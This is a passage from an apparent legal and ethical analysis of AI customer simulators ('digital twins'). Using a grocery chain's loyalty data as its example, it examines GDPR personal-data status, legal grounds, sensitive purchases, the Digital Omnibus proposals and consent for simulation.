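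A stored profile, including the parts that a model inferred, is personal data for the chain too, even if it is turned into a list of numbers that only software can read. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024).

### What someone could get out of the weights

Model weights are harder to classify because training mixes many people's data into numbers that nobody can read as records. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion, partly to settle whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB concluded that regulators have to decide case by case.

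A model cannot be anonymous if its purpose is to provide information about the people in its training data. The EDPB's example is a model tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. An adapter trained on one member's purchases to imitate her shopping is hard to distinguish from that example.

Other models must meet two conditions. The likelihood that someone using reasonable means could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself must be insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough.

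Research on *memorisation*, in which a model's weights retain training examples closely enough to reproduce them, is relevant to both conditions. In a 2021 study that the EDPB cites, Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. The grocery chain's model could reveal data in the same way if its training text included card numbers and someone entered one of them. Complaints are a particular risk because members may mention their address or an illness in them.

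*Membership inference* reveals less. An attacker who already has someone's record tries to discover whether it was in the training set. Models usually fit examples they were trained on better than new ones, so unusually high confidence about a record suggests that it was included. Shokri and colleagues, in another study on the EDPB's list, tried this in 2017 on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 retail customers' purchase records. Their attack was correct about 94% of the time for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Those were simple classifiers rather than language models, so we can't apply the figures to a modern simulator, but they show that purchase data can leave traces of individuals in a model.

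An attacker learns little from finding out that a member's purchases were in a training set of 300,000 loyalty cards. They would learn much more if the chain had trained the model only on members who buy gluten-free food or who had complained about a pharmacy counter. In either case, a successful attack is a sign that the weights retain something about individuals and that a stronger attack might recover more.

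The chain can run this test better than an outsider can. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference usually can't prove that a model used someone's data, because outsiders have no comparable model trained without that data, so they can't tell how often the attack gives a false alarm. The chain can leave a random tenth of its members out of training and check whether the attack distinguishes them from the rest. It can also plant invented shopping histories in the training data and try to extract them from the simulator. It should report results separately for the members who are easiest to detect, because an attack that is barely better than chance on average may still identify a few people with near certainty, and they are likely to be those with unusual baskets.

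The chain can't rely only on a filter that blocks answers revealing personal data, because the EDPB wants the assessment to also cover direct access to the model, including by people not meant to have it. The Large Behavior Model's accuracy was near chance when the prompt contained no customer evidence, which is encouraging, but nobody in that experiment tried to extract the training data.

Even if the model's weights were anonymous, the GDPR would still apply to other parts of the simulator. Each time staff put a member's history into the prompt, they process her personal data again.

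### Whether a simulated answer is about anyone

Suppose the chain uses a member's twin to predict how the member would react to higher nappy prices, and the twin predicts that the member would pay 10% more. The member has never said this, and it may be false.

The argument for treating the reply as her personal data follows from *Nowak*. The chain knows which member the twin copies, and the reply is an assessment of how she would behave. Its accuracy doesn't matter. The EDPB writes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. A rule that covered only correct guesses would leave a member unprotected in the cases where she most needs to object.

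A company can argue, however, that the reply is fiction and shows how a language model completes a prompt rather than anything about the customer. *YS and Others* (2014) gives this argument some support. In that case, the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a file about an asylum seeker's residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. The argument works best for a chatbot test like NatWest's. If the chain has an angry twin complain about a missing delivery, records only whether the chatbot handled the complaint, and deletes the conversation, the purpose is to judge the chatbot and there is no effect on the member.

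The first argument is stronger whenever the chain keeps the reply or uses it to decide how to treat the member, because the reply is then linked to her in the same way as any other note in her file. The second argument is somewhat persuasive for the deleted conversation, although the invented complaint may still repeat true details of her order. Accepting that argument would also save the chain little work, because the prompt contained her real records. None of these judgments was about a simulation, so a company could still argue the point in court.

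If 62% of 20,000 simulated members prefer one slogan, that statistic isn't personal data about any of them. The same goes for a segment persona that represents families on tight budgets, as long as the group is large and the persona doesn't reproduce a recognisable shopper. Shopify's method carries some risk of doing so because it writes each profile from a real visit.

A persona's answer becomes personal data when the company applies it to a particular customer. Suppose a chain's persona for tight-budget families tolerates a 5% price rise. If the chain uses this only to plan its general prices, the answer describes a type of household. But if it then tags a member's card as "tight-budget family" and withdraws her discount because the persona would accept that, the answer becomes a prediction about her. The tag is also an inference about her. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias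 and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for ethical reasons. It gives the example of a clinic that lacks data on a patient called Diego and uses a model of "patients like Diego" instead. The model, whatever the vendor calls it, raises the same concerns as a personal twin once the clinic treats it as revealing how Diego himself thinks.

Applied to the grocery chain, the test gives these answers:

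| Part of the simulator | Personal data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| Till log, app clicks and messages | Yes, because the chain can look up the member |
| The same records, coded, held by a vendor without the key | Yes for the chain; for the vendor, it depends on whether it could realistically identify anyone |
| A member's stored profile | Yes, including inferences that are wrong |
| An adapter trained on one member | Yes, because it exists to imitate her |
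| Weights trained on all members | Assume so until tests for extraction and membership inference show otherwise |
| A twin's answer | Yes if the chain keeps it or uses it about the member; arguable if it only scores a chatbot |
| A segment persona's answer | No for a large group; yes once the chain applies it to one member |

### How California treats inferences

For members in California, the state's Consumer Privacy Act leads to much the same result more directly, because it lists inferences among the kinds of personal information. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that this includes inferences a business generates itself and never shares, if the business draws them from the kinds of information listed in the Act and uses them to build a profile of the consumer. This applies whether the business got the underlying facts from the consumer,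 a data broker or public records.

The need for a profile excludes some trivial cases, such as Bonta's example of a business that works out a customer's nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel. A customer twin is almost certainly covered because it consists of predictions about one person's preferences and behaviour, but a persona that the chain never connects to a member is not covered. The opinion is persuasive, but courts don't have to follow it.

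California's definition also covers information about a household, such as data from a loyalty card shared by a family, whereas under the GDPR the chain has to consider which family member the data relate to. Since 2025 the Act has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This is close to the EDPB's test for weights, although the Act doesn't specify how likely the output has to be.

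### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It covered both the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Act amendment has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendment is still a proposal in December 2026, so the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) hasn't changed.

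The Commission wanted to amend that definition so that information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. It also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both proposals. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they argued that a definition should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

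The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would keep the existing definition of personal data and add rules on pseudonymisation elsewhere in the law. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that, under a September draft of those rules, pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. That would put the principle from *EDPS v SRB* into legislation.

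The Council would let companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, where they have a legitimate interest, and would keep people's right to object. Rudl (2026) calls this legal ground shaky in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The Council also supports an exception for using sensitive data to develop and run AI systems, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

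The Commission also proposed to loosen Article 22, which restricts significant decisions made entirely by machines. The change would let a company automate such a decision when a contract required one, even if an employee could have made it. The Council's first draft appeared to drop the Commission's redesign of the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

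Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council. Its members still have many proposed changes to settle. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. Even the Commission's original definition would have done little for the grocery chain, because the chain can identify its own members. It would mainly have helped a vendor that trains a model on coded records and cannot find out whose they are.

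## Choosing a legal ground for building the simulator in Europe

Most parts of the grocery chain's simulator contain personal data, so the chain needs a legal ground for building it and for each way of using it. Three of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR could apply: the member's consent, necessity for a contract with the member, and the chain's legitimate interests. The other three cover legal duties, saving lives and public tasks, which are unrelated to testing slogans.

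The GDPR does not rank these grounds, as the EDPB notes in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. But the chain must choose one before it starts, and a poor choice is hard to correct later. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company that asked for consent cannot fall back on legitimate interests if the consent proves invalid. If a regulator finds that the chain trained a model without a valid ground, it can fine the chain and order it to erase the records concerned. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the chain to erase the whole training set or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

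A company that buys a model from a vendor still faces this problem. The EDPB wants regulators to ask whether the buyer checked where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach.

Opinion 28/2024 advises regulators to look at the stages of processing separately, so the chain could use different legal grounds for different stages. It could rely on legitimate interests to replay old complaints and on consent to interview a panel.

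### What each ground requires

| Ground | What it requires | When it fails | What the member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A free, specific, informed and unambiguous "yes" | Refusing costs her something, or one tick covers several purposes | Withdraw at any time; take a copy of the data she supplied |
| Contract | Processing that is indispensable to what she signed up for | The service would work without it | Take a copy of the data she supplied, but not object |
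| Legitimate interests | A lawful interest, no equally effective but milder method, and a balance that doesn't favour her | The chain has a milder method, or her interests weigh more | Object, with an absolute right to stop direct marketing |

Consent gives members the most control, and it suits customer twins. If a member withdraws, the chain deletes her profile and stops putting her records into prompts. Consent suits a population model less well because nobody can isolate one member's purchases in the weights. If the weights still contain personal data about her, the chain may have to retrain the model. A simulator built only from members who consent may also misjudge those who refuse, because the two groups probably differ.

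The EU Court of Justice interpreted necessity for a contract narrowly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which limits this ground even though every member has accepted the loyalty scheme's terms. In that case, between Facebook's owner and Germany's competition authority, Meta was linking people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The Court ruled that a contract can justify such processing only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the main thing the contract promises (ruling reproduced in EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023). The Court doubted that personalised content met that standard, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

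The chain has delivered the loyalty scheme's points and discounts for years without simulating its members, so the simulator does not seem necessary to the contract. The contract ground might work if a member signed up for an app feature that imitates her choices to plan her weekly shop. Even then, it would cover only the planning, not the chain's use of the same simulation to test messages and prices.

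### The test for legitimate interests

Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, complains that companies often seek consent almost by reflex, although it is hard to obtain and people can withdraw it. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, adopted on 10 November, warns against treating this ground as a last resort, but also against choosing it because it seems less demanding. To rely on it, a company must pass three tests, on its interest, its need for the data and the balance against people's rights, and document the result before processing the data.

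An interest is the benefit the company wants, and the purpose is what it does with the data to get it. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative, so "gaining future insights into our members" would be too vague. The interest can be purely commercial, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a 2024 case about the Dutch tennis association (Privacy Laws & Business, *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment*, 2024). The EDPB's examples for AI include developing a conversational agent to assist users, which is close to the chain's chatbot project.

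To be necessary, the processing must serve the company's purpose, and the company must have no less intrusive way of achieving that purpose just as effectively. A company can't claim to need personal data if a model without it would work as well. The EDPB quotes Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court, who wrote that it is not enough for processing "merely to be of use to the controller", meaning the organisation in charge of the data.

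This makes the accuracy tests legally relevant. In the Columbia experiments, twins built from 500 of a person's answers were hardly more accurate on new subjects than twins built from demographics alone. A company that gets the same result in its own tests will struggle to show that it needs the additional records, but if its full twins are much more accurate, that is its best evidence of necessity. The chain should compare full twins with demographics-only twins on a small sample before it loads 300,000 shopping histories, because the assessment has to come first.

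The chain also has to consider how few people it could model. A recruited panel of 3,000 members may predict the best slogan as well as a simulation of everyone. Synthetic records are another option, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, tells developers to consider them before collecting personal data. That draft covers only data taken from the internet, but the GDPR's duty to minimise data applies generally. The tennis judgment raises a further difficulty for any company that knows its customers. The Court observed that the association could have asked its members before passing their details to sponsors, and the chain can likewise ask its members in the app.

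The next step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. According to Opinion 28/2024, regulators should consider how private the data are, how much the company holds on each person, whether it combines data sets, and what could happen to people as a result. Financial and location data can have a serious impact even though the GDPR doesn't class them as sensitive, and a till log contains some of both. Benefits to the person also count. The EDPB wants separate assessments for people whose data trained the model and people whose data go into it later. For example, a former member's data might have shaped the model's weights even though that person never receives an offer, while a new member could lose a discount because of a model trained on other people's data.

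Much depends on what people could reasonably have expected when they handed over the data. A direct relationship with customers helps, because the company can easily tell them about the model. But the EDPB says that mentioning AI development in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect it. Members of a loyalty scheme probably expect the chain to count their purchases and send them coupons, but few would expect its staff to interview a simulation of them.

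If the balance is unfavourable, a company can add safeguards. The EDPB's suggestions include:

- waiting for a time between assembling the training data and using them, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before processing starts;
- erasing people's data on request even where the GDPR would not require it;
- replacing names and addresses in the training text with invented ones;
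- publishing the balancing assessment.

The chain could do all of these cheaply, because it can contact every member and hasn't trained the model yet.

The EDPB's position on safeguards seems to have shifted. In its 2024 opinion, it wrote that companies shouldn't confuse mitigating measures with steps the GDPR already requires. According to Wery, the November 2026 guidelines include the safeguards required by the GDPR in the balancing test, along with the benefits of the processing. They also recognise commercial interests more, while accepting that some legitimate interests weigh more than others. This helps the chain a little, because its careful security and short storage periods now count in its favour, but they don't make people any more likely to expect simulation. Wery considers it unresolved how far a regulator may replace a company's reasonable judgement with its own.

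Companies have often failed this test. In March, the EDPB (2026) published a digest of decisions on which national regulators had cooperated across borders. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that most of the companies in it failed the balancing step, and that some had not done their assessment before they started. McIntyre (2026), who wrote the digest, was surprised in *Legitimate interest in practice* by how much the concept of legitimate interest can differ between member states. For a chain with shops in several countries, one national regulator's approval may therefore not be enough.

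### How far the Court let Meta go

Meta had also argued that it could rely on legitimate interests. In its 2023 judgment, the Court allowed this only if Meta had told users which interest it was pursuing, Meta used only the data strictly necessary for that interest, and users' interests and rights did not outweigh it. The Court found that personalised advertising could not justify the processing, even though it funds Facebook. According to the law firm Matheson, the Court stressed that the processing was extensive because it involved potentially unlimited data.

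The Court was only slightly more receptive to product improvement, the interest most makers of simulators would name. It didn't rule this interest out in principle, but doubted that it could override users' rights, particularly a child's, given the scale of the processing, its significant impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it.

A grocer can fairly reply that, unlike Meta, it doesn't follow people across the internet. Its till log covers only its own shops, and members know the log exists. The grocer's case becomes more like Meta's if it adds app clicks, service messages and a data broker's guesses about income to each member's profile.

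In *Schrems v Meta*, decided in October 2024, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems objected to Facebook's use of his data for advertising. The Court held that data minimisation forbids a company to pool everything it has obtained about people and analyse it to target advertisements, with no time limit and no distinction between kinds of data, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). Minimisation applies whichever legal ground a company chooses. One reaction, quoted by Fortune (2024), was that Meta may use only a small part of its data for advertising, "even when users consent to ads". The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the judgment particularly relevant to social networks and to businesses that rely on extensive data aggregation to target advertising. A loyalty scheme can easily become a business of this kind.

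The court didn't specify how many months of data are too many. The chain can look for a limit by shortening the histories it gives its twins and measuring how much accuracy falls. If twelve months of purchases predict the next shop as well as five years do, the chain has no good reason to use the older four years.

Neither judgment was about training an AI model. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered that in May 2025, when a consumer organisation tried to stop Meta training its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a preliminary assessment, the court refused the injunction and accepted legitimate interests as the ground. It took into account that Meta had announced the plan and that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling shows that a company can train on its users' data without their consent. But those users had chosen to make their posts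 public, and shoppers don't make their grocery purchases public by scanning a card. The Digital Omnibus, if adopted, would confirm legitimate interests as a ground for AI training.

### Reusing records collected for another purpose

The chain recorded purchases to award points, send offers and handle refunds. *Purpose limitation*, in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, prohibits it from later using those records for an incompatible purpose. Article 6(4) gives five factors for judging compatibility: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

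These factors favour replaying a complaint to improve complaint handling, because the purposes are closely linked and the member suffers no consequence if the chain deletes the result. They weigh against using the same complaint to estimate how much annoyance a member will tolerate before she leaves, because she wrote it to get her money back and the chain would be using it against her.

Even if building the simulator is compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, the company may still need a separate legal ground. Recital 50 says that a compatible reuse doesn't need one, but recitals only explain the law. The contract under which the chain awards points does not cover simulation, so it cannot supply that ground. A careful company will both check compatibility and establish a separate ground. If it originally collected the data with consent, it should expect to need consent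 again.

Statistical work has an easier path, because Article 5(1)(b) treats further processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose, provided the company applies Article 89's safeguards, such as pseudonymising the data where it can. Recital 162 explains that the result must be aggregate data rather than personal data, and that nobody may use the result or the underlying records to support measures or decisions about any particular person.

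A company can plausibly argue that training a population model serves a statistical purpose. Training condenses many customers' purchases into general patterns, and the EDPB describes a model's parameters as representing "statistical relationships between the training data". The purpose can be commercial, since the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in 2013 that statistical purposes include big-data applications for market research. Under Recital 162 of the GDPR, companies can also use statistical results for other purposes later. If a retail chain asks the model which slogan most of its members prefer, the answer is a percentage, as it would be in a survey.

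The argument against calling the training statistical is that a population model, unlike a survey table, can imitate individual customers. Its weights may contain personal data, in which case the result of training is not purely aggregate. When staff enter one customer's history, the model returns a prediction about her. Companies pay for population models largely to get such predictions, so the word "statistical" would describe only part of what they do.

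The objection holds for the model as vendors usually sell it, but a company could build a version to which it doesn't apply. The chain would have to test the weights for extraction and membership inference, release only group results, and prevent staff from querying individual members. A general price change based on those results would still affect every member without being a decision about any particular one. If the marketing department later used the same weights to choose whose discount to withdraw, the statistical argument would no longer hold. The chain therefore needs technical barriers against individual queries as well as a promise in its privacy notice. It would still need a ground under Article 6, since the statistical rule deals only with compatibility.

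### Purchases that reveal health or beliefs

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless one of its own conditions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. For a retailer, the realistic condition is explicit consent, which the member must give in a clear statement about those data. The condition for statistics applies only where EU or national law provides for it.

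The Court of Justice has interpreted the prohibition on processing sensitive data broadly. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, it held that the prohibition covers data about a user's visits to websites related to a sensitive subject, and orders placed there, whenever processing the data allows sensitive information about the user or anyone else to be revealed. In *Schrems*, it held that Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

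Pharmacy purchases are the clearest example for a grocer. The *Lindenapotheke* case concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. In October 2024, the Court held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when the medicine needs no prescription. A probable link to the customer's own health is enough, even though she might be buying for a relative. If the chain has pharmacy counters where members scan their cards, it almost certainly needs their explicit consent before putting records of those purchases into a simulator.

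Purchases outside the pharmacy are harder to classify. Gluten-free bread may suggest coeliac disease, and a year of buying halal meat suggests a religion, but many people buy both for other reasons. If Article 9 covered every purchase from which a model could infer something sensitive, it would cover most of the till log. For a list of groceries, a retailer can reasonably argue that the rulings concerned websites and products with an obvious connection to a sensitive subject. That argument fails once the chain labels a member "probably coeliac" or uses her twin to predict how she votes, because the chain is then deliberately producing sensitive information.

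The chain should remove pharmacy lines and other obvious indicators before training, and block questions about health, religion and politics. Removal may not be enough, because small models in the German panel study predicted held-back answers, including some about health, from the rest of a person's record. The chain should run the same check on a consenting sample to see whether its simulator can still predict the removed information.

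### The grocery chain's three uses

The chatbot test has the strongest claim to legitimate interests. Better handling of complaints is a lawful and specific aim, and members benefit if it works. NatWest's researchers used only hundreds of transcripts each time they checked their twins, so the chain needs perhaps a thousand past complaints rather than the records of 300,000 people. It should replace names and order numbers, leave out complaints about medicines or illness, and let members opt out beforehand. It should also delete the simulated conversations after scoring the chatbot. The chain should first try invented complaints, which might remove the need for real ones, but it can plausibly argue that real customers are confused and angry in ways its staff would not think of.

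For the weekly offers, the legal ground depends on how the chain uses the result. Choosing one slogan for everybody requires only a group percentage, which the chain could get from segment personas or a consenting panel, so a twin of every member is hard to justify as necessary. If a population model clearly did better than both in a trial, legitimate interests could support training it on a limited period of coded purchases. Choosing a different message for each member according to what persuades her twin is closer to the advertising in the Meta cases. EU law on electronic communications also generally requires consent, regardless of legitimate interests, for marketing emails (with an exception for existing customers) and for reading phone data that the app doesn't need to work. The chain may therefore need consent to use members' clicks even if it has another ground for using their purchases.

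Price tests are the hardest to defend. The chain can plan general prices without simulating anyone, by studying how total sales changed after earlier price changes, as retailers have long done. To justify using the simulator, it would have to show that simulated members predict the response to a price change better. The evidence so far is weak, since tuning the Large Behavior Model to customers' segments did little to improve its predictions about promotions.

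If the chain wants to set a discount for each member, a member's interest in paying less conflicts directly with the chain's interest in finding out how much she would pay. She could not have expected the chain to use the records that earned her points to set her discount, and deleting them afterwards would not return any extra money she had paid. Legitimate interests would very probably fail as the legal ground. The chain would need her consent, and she has little reason to give it if she understands that the chain wants to simulate how large a price rise she would accept.

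## Asking people for consent to be simulated

Suppose a member of the grocery chain has ticked a box that lets the chain analyse her purchases. An employee then asks her simulated twin whether she would keep shopping there if her husband lost his job. She has never discussed this with the chain and might have refused to. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that ticking the box doesn't cover this use, because consenting to data processing is not the same as consenting to be modelled or simulated. On this view, the chain may have a legal ground for simulating her without consent but still have an ethical duty to give her a say.

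### Why permission to use data does not cover simulation

A clinic is treating Diego, the hypothetical patient, for depression. He might agree to let it use his records for his care without realising that it will feed them into a digital twin of him and test treatments on it. Staff could use the twin to predict whether a blunt message would motivate him or deepen his shame, and whether involving his family would help. If Diego says that involving them would do harm and the twin predicts the opposite, his therapist has to decide whether to trust Diego or the prediction.

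A shopper has much less control over a simulation of herself than over her records. She decides what to buy with her card and what to write to customer service, but staff can ask the simulation about anything and get an answer she had no chance to refuse or qualify. Bonagiri and colleagues add that the harm can begin once staff start to trust that answer, before anyone makes a decision about her.

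One objection to requiring consent is that recommenders already predict things shoppers never told anyone, and few people think they need special permission. Bonagiri and colleagues reply that twins differ from ordinary profiling because they are presented as models of how a person thinks. That reply works for Diego's clinic but less well for a grocer whose twin only predicts oat milk sales. The range of questions staff can ask is a more useful dividing line. A model that can only rank products is a recommender, whatever the vendor calls it. If staff can also ask about a member's marriage, debts and politics, the company needs permission beyond what the member gives by scanning a card.

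Bonagiri and colleagues use the term *shadow twin* for a model of someone's thinking that an organisation builds without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The organisation can build it from purchases, platform logs, bought-in data or information from other people. They expect organisations to use shadow twins to personalise prices, test ways of persuading people and choose when to approach them. A twin can still be a shadow twin even if the person has been told about it. If the chain announced its plans in a privacy notice and a regulator accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, its 300,000 twins would still be shadow twins, even though they would be lawful.

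They propose *layered consent*, which requires separate permission to collect data, model the person, simulate them, act on the result, let the twin act in the person's name, share it with others and reuse it for something new. Diego could allow the clinic to simulate his treatment but refuse to let it simulate his family or share anything with an insurer. Layered consent is meant to prevent "consent laundering", where a company treats agreement to one thing as agreement to another. It builds on dynamic consent, which medical researchers developed so that participants could change detailed preferences online during a study.

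Seven questions are a lot to ask someone who only wants a grocery discount. People who face too many privacy choices tire of them and choose badly, so a company that asks about every layer at sign-up may get consent that means little.

### When it is acceptable to copy a person

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions under which anyone may create a *digital duplicate*, an AI simulation of a real person. The term covers customer twins as well as chatbots that imitate professors or dead relatives. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) lists the conditions as consent, at least some positive value, transparency, steps to reduce harm, and a context that doesn't call for the real person. A duplicate that meets all five is permissible, though it may still be unwise.

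For a customer twin, transparency has to mean telling the person it copies. With most duplicates, the usual worry is that someone will talk to one and mistake it for the original. The grocery chain's staff know they are talking to software, but the member it copies may not know it exists.

Danaher and Nyholm also think people should be able to inspect a duplicate before others use it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of AI coding tools, suggests that a company could allow this. Participants spend about two minutes on a consent page that explains what the researchers collect, who reads it and how long they keep it. Participants later mark individual messages from "the simulated you" and rate the simulation as a whole.

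The condition about context rules out some uses even if everyone consents. If the chain is thinking of closing a village shop, it should ask the shop's customers themselves, however accurate their twins are.

Fenwick and Jurcys want people to own their twins, with the right to exclude others and to benefit from the value of their data. They would treat unauthorised duplication as identity theft. Jurcys co-founded a personal-data company that could benefit from such rules. Bonagiri and colleagues reject ownership and prefer enforceable rights to see, correct, restrict and retire a twin. Their approach suits the grocery chain better, because nobody can say which part of a population model belongs to which of the 300,000 members. Members who owned their twins could also sell them, and those who most needed money would probably sell first.

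### The case for simulating people without asking

Simulation can spare people distress. CVS Health uses twins partly to avoid making patients relive bad experiences, sometimes for a product that never reaches the market. Peng and colleagues found twins very inaccurate, but they also acknowledge that researchers can question a simulation repeatedly and put it through harmful scenarios without hurting anybody.

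Simulation can also replace experiments on real customers. If the grocery chain doesn't test a price rise on simulated members, it may raise prices in ten shops and count how many people leave. Shoppers there would pay more without having agreed to be in an experiment, whereas a simulated trial would not charge them anything extra.

CVS Health gives patients with chronic conditions as an example of people whom ordinary research misses. They are slow and expensive to survey but have a large effect on health outcomes. The company describes its simulations as an amplification of people's voices. A strict consent rule could exclude such patients again, because people who never answer surveys are unlikely to answer consent requests.

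If a simulation shows only that 62% of simulated members prefer the shorter of two slogans, it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed. Shopkeepers have long studied their sales without asking each customer. Requiring consent for every statistic would stop a lot of harmless work and leave companies with figures that represent only the people who agreed.

These arguments are strong for a chatbot test or a choice between slogans, but weaker when the subject is sensitive, because the twin's answer is a guess about something the patient may have wanted to keep private. The argument about hard-to-reach groups is also weaker because the Columbia twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, so simulation may misrepresent some of the people it is supposed to include.

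Bonagiri and colleagues accept that simulation can reduce harm, but they worry that organisations will use it to replace participation, because real people are slower, cost more and may resist. An aggregate result can also hurt people, even when no employee looks at an individual twin. If the chain raises prices because simulated families tolerated the increase, real families pay more.

### Consent at Stanford, at CVS Health and at the till

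Park and colleagues asked for consent before their participants could start the interview. They did not release the twins built from the interviews to the public (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*). Researchers can get aggregated answers to a fixed set of tasks, but must pass a review before they can see individual answers to open-ended tasks.

Accounts differ on how much control participants had. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (January 2025) reports that the team had set up a log of every twin's use, and that participants could see what their twins were doing, control them completely and withdraw consent. But in their policy brief four months later, Park and colleagues wrote only that they had "proposed the possibility of an audit log". The brief is the researchers' own account, so it's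 safer to treat the log as a good proposal than as a safeguard that participants used. Even with such a log, participants who withdrew couldn't easily have their answers removed from the open model that the team trained on the panel.

CVS Health describes all 2.9 million responses behind its simulator as "consented", but its playbook does not explain what people consented to. It isn't clear that someone who agrees to an interview about her pharmacy has also agreed to let software keep answering questions in her place the following year. The company also does not explain how long the permission lasts, how a participant can withdraw, or whether withdrawal would remove her data from a twin it has already calibrated.

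CVS Health used its twins to combine about 50 past studies of customers and patients. Some of those people presumably took part before the simulator existed, so they could have agreed to this use only if the company asked them again or had originally asked for very broad permission. Participants may not have expected the company's planned simulated markets either. CVS Health may have good answers to these concerns, and it could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing its consent form.

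Ordinary loyalty schemes start with much less consent. A shopper usually signs up to get points and discounts, and accepts terms that let the retailer analyse her purchases and tailor its offers. If she objects to being simulated, her simplest option is to stop using the card and lose the discounts.

### What customers think of it

First Insight's *The Digital Twin Delusion* reports a survey of 1,303 American consumers, of whom 48% had never heard of digital twins. Once they learned what twins were, 69% said they would trust a brand less for using them, and 42% said they would lose significant trust or stop buying. 55% preferred that brands ask them directly, and 8% preferred AI simulation. Among Generation Z, 59% named lack of consent as a concern.

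First Insight sells retailers a rival method based on feedback from real consumers, so it benefits if twins look dangerous. It doesn't publish the survey questions or explain how it chose the respondents. Its article describes twins as simulating people "without asking them anything", and similar wording in the survey could have put many respondents off. It is also easier to threaten a boycott in a survey than to change supermarkets. The results are a reason to expect some hostility, but the grocery chain can't use them to estimate how many members it would lose. It could learn more by describing its plans neutrally to a few hundred randomly chosen members.

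Peng and colleagues have stronger evidence on a related practice, online advertising. In one of their 19 studies, roughly 1,200 Americans each rated how much one of six practices would violate their privacy, on a scale starting at 1 ("not at all"). Each person's digital twin then answered the same question.

| Practice | People's average | Twins' average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adverts and no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 | – |
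| Untargeted adverts | 2.13 | 1.00 | – |
| Adverts based only on the current website | 2.66 | 1.00 | – |
| Adverts aimed at a group, browsing data stay on the device | 4.67 | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Adverts aimed at the individual, browsing data stay on the device | 4.46 | 2.82 | −0.07 |
| Adverts aimed at the individual, tracking across websites | 5.47 | 4.60 | 0.09 |

People objected about as much to group targeting as to individual targeting when their data stayed on the device. If the same is true of simulation, the chain won't reassure many members by replacing their individual digital twins with personas that represent customer segments.

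### Why a company cannot ask the simulator for consent

The same study shows why the chain can't learn what members would accept by asking their twins. The twins rated every practice as less of a violation than the people did. The correlations between people's ratings and their twins' ratings were close to zero, so a person who objected strongly was no more likely than anyone else to have a twin that did. For the three mildest practices, every twin gave the lowest possible rating.

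The difference was largest for group targeting with data kept on the device, which the twins rated almost two points more favourably than people did, compared with a difference of 0.9 for full tracking. Companies promote such designs as protecting privacy. A company that used twins to check whether a technical safeguard would satisfy its customers would probably be falsely reassured.

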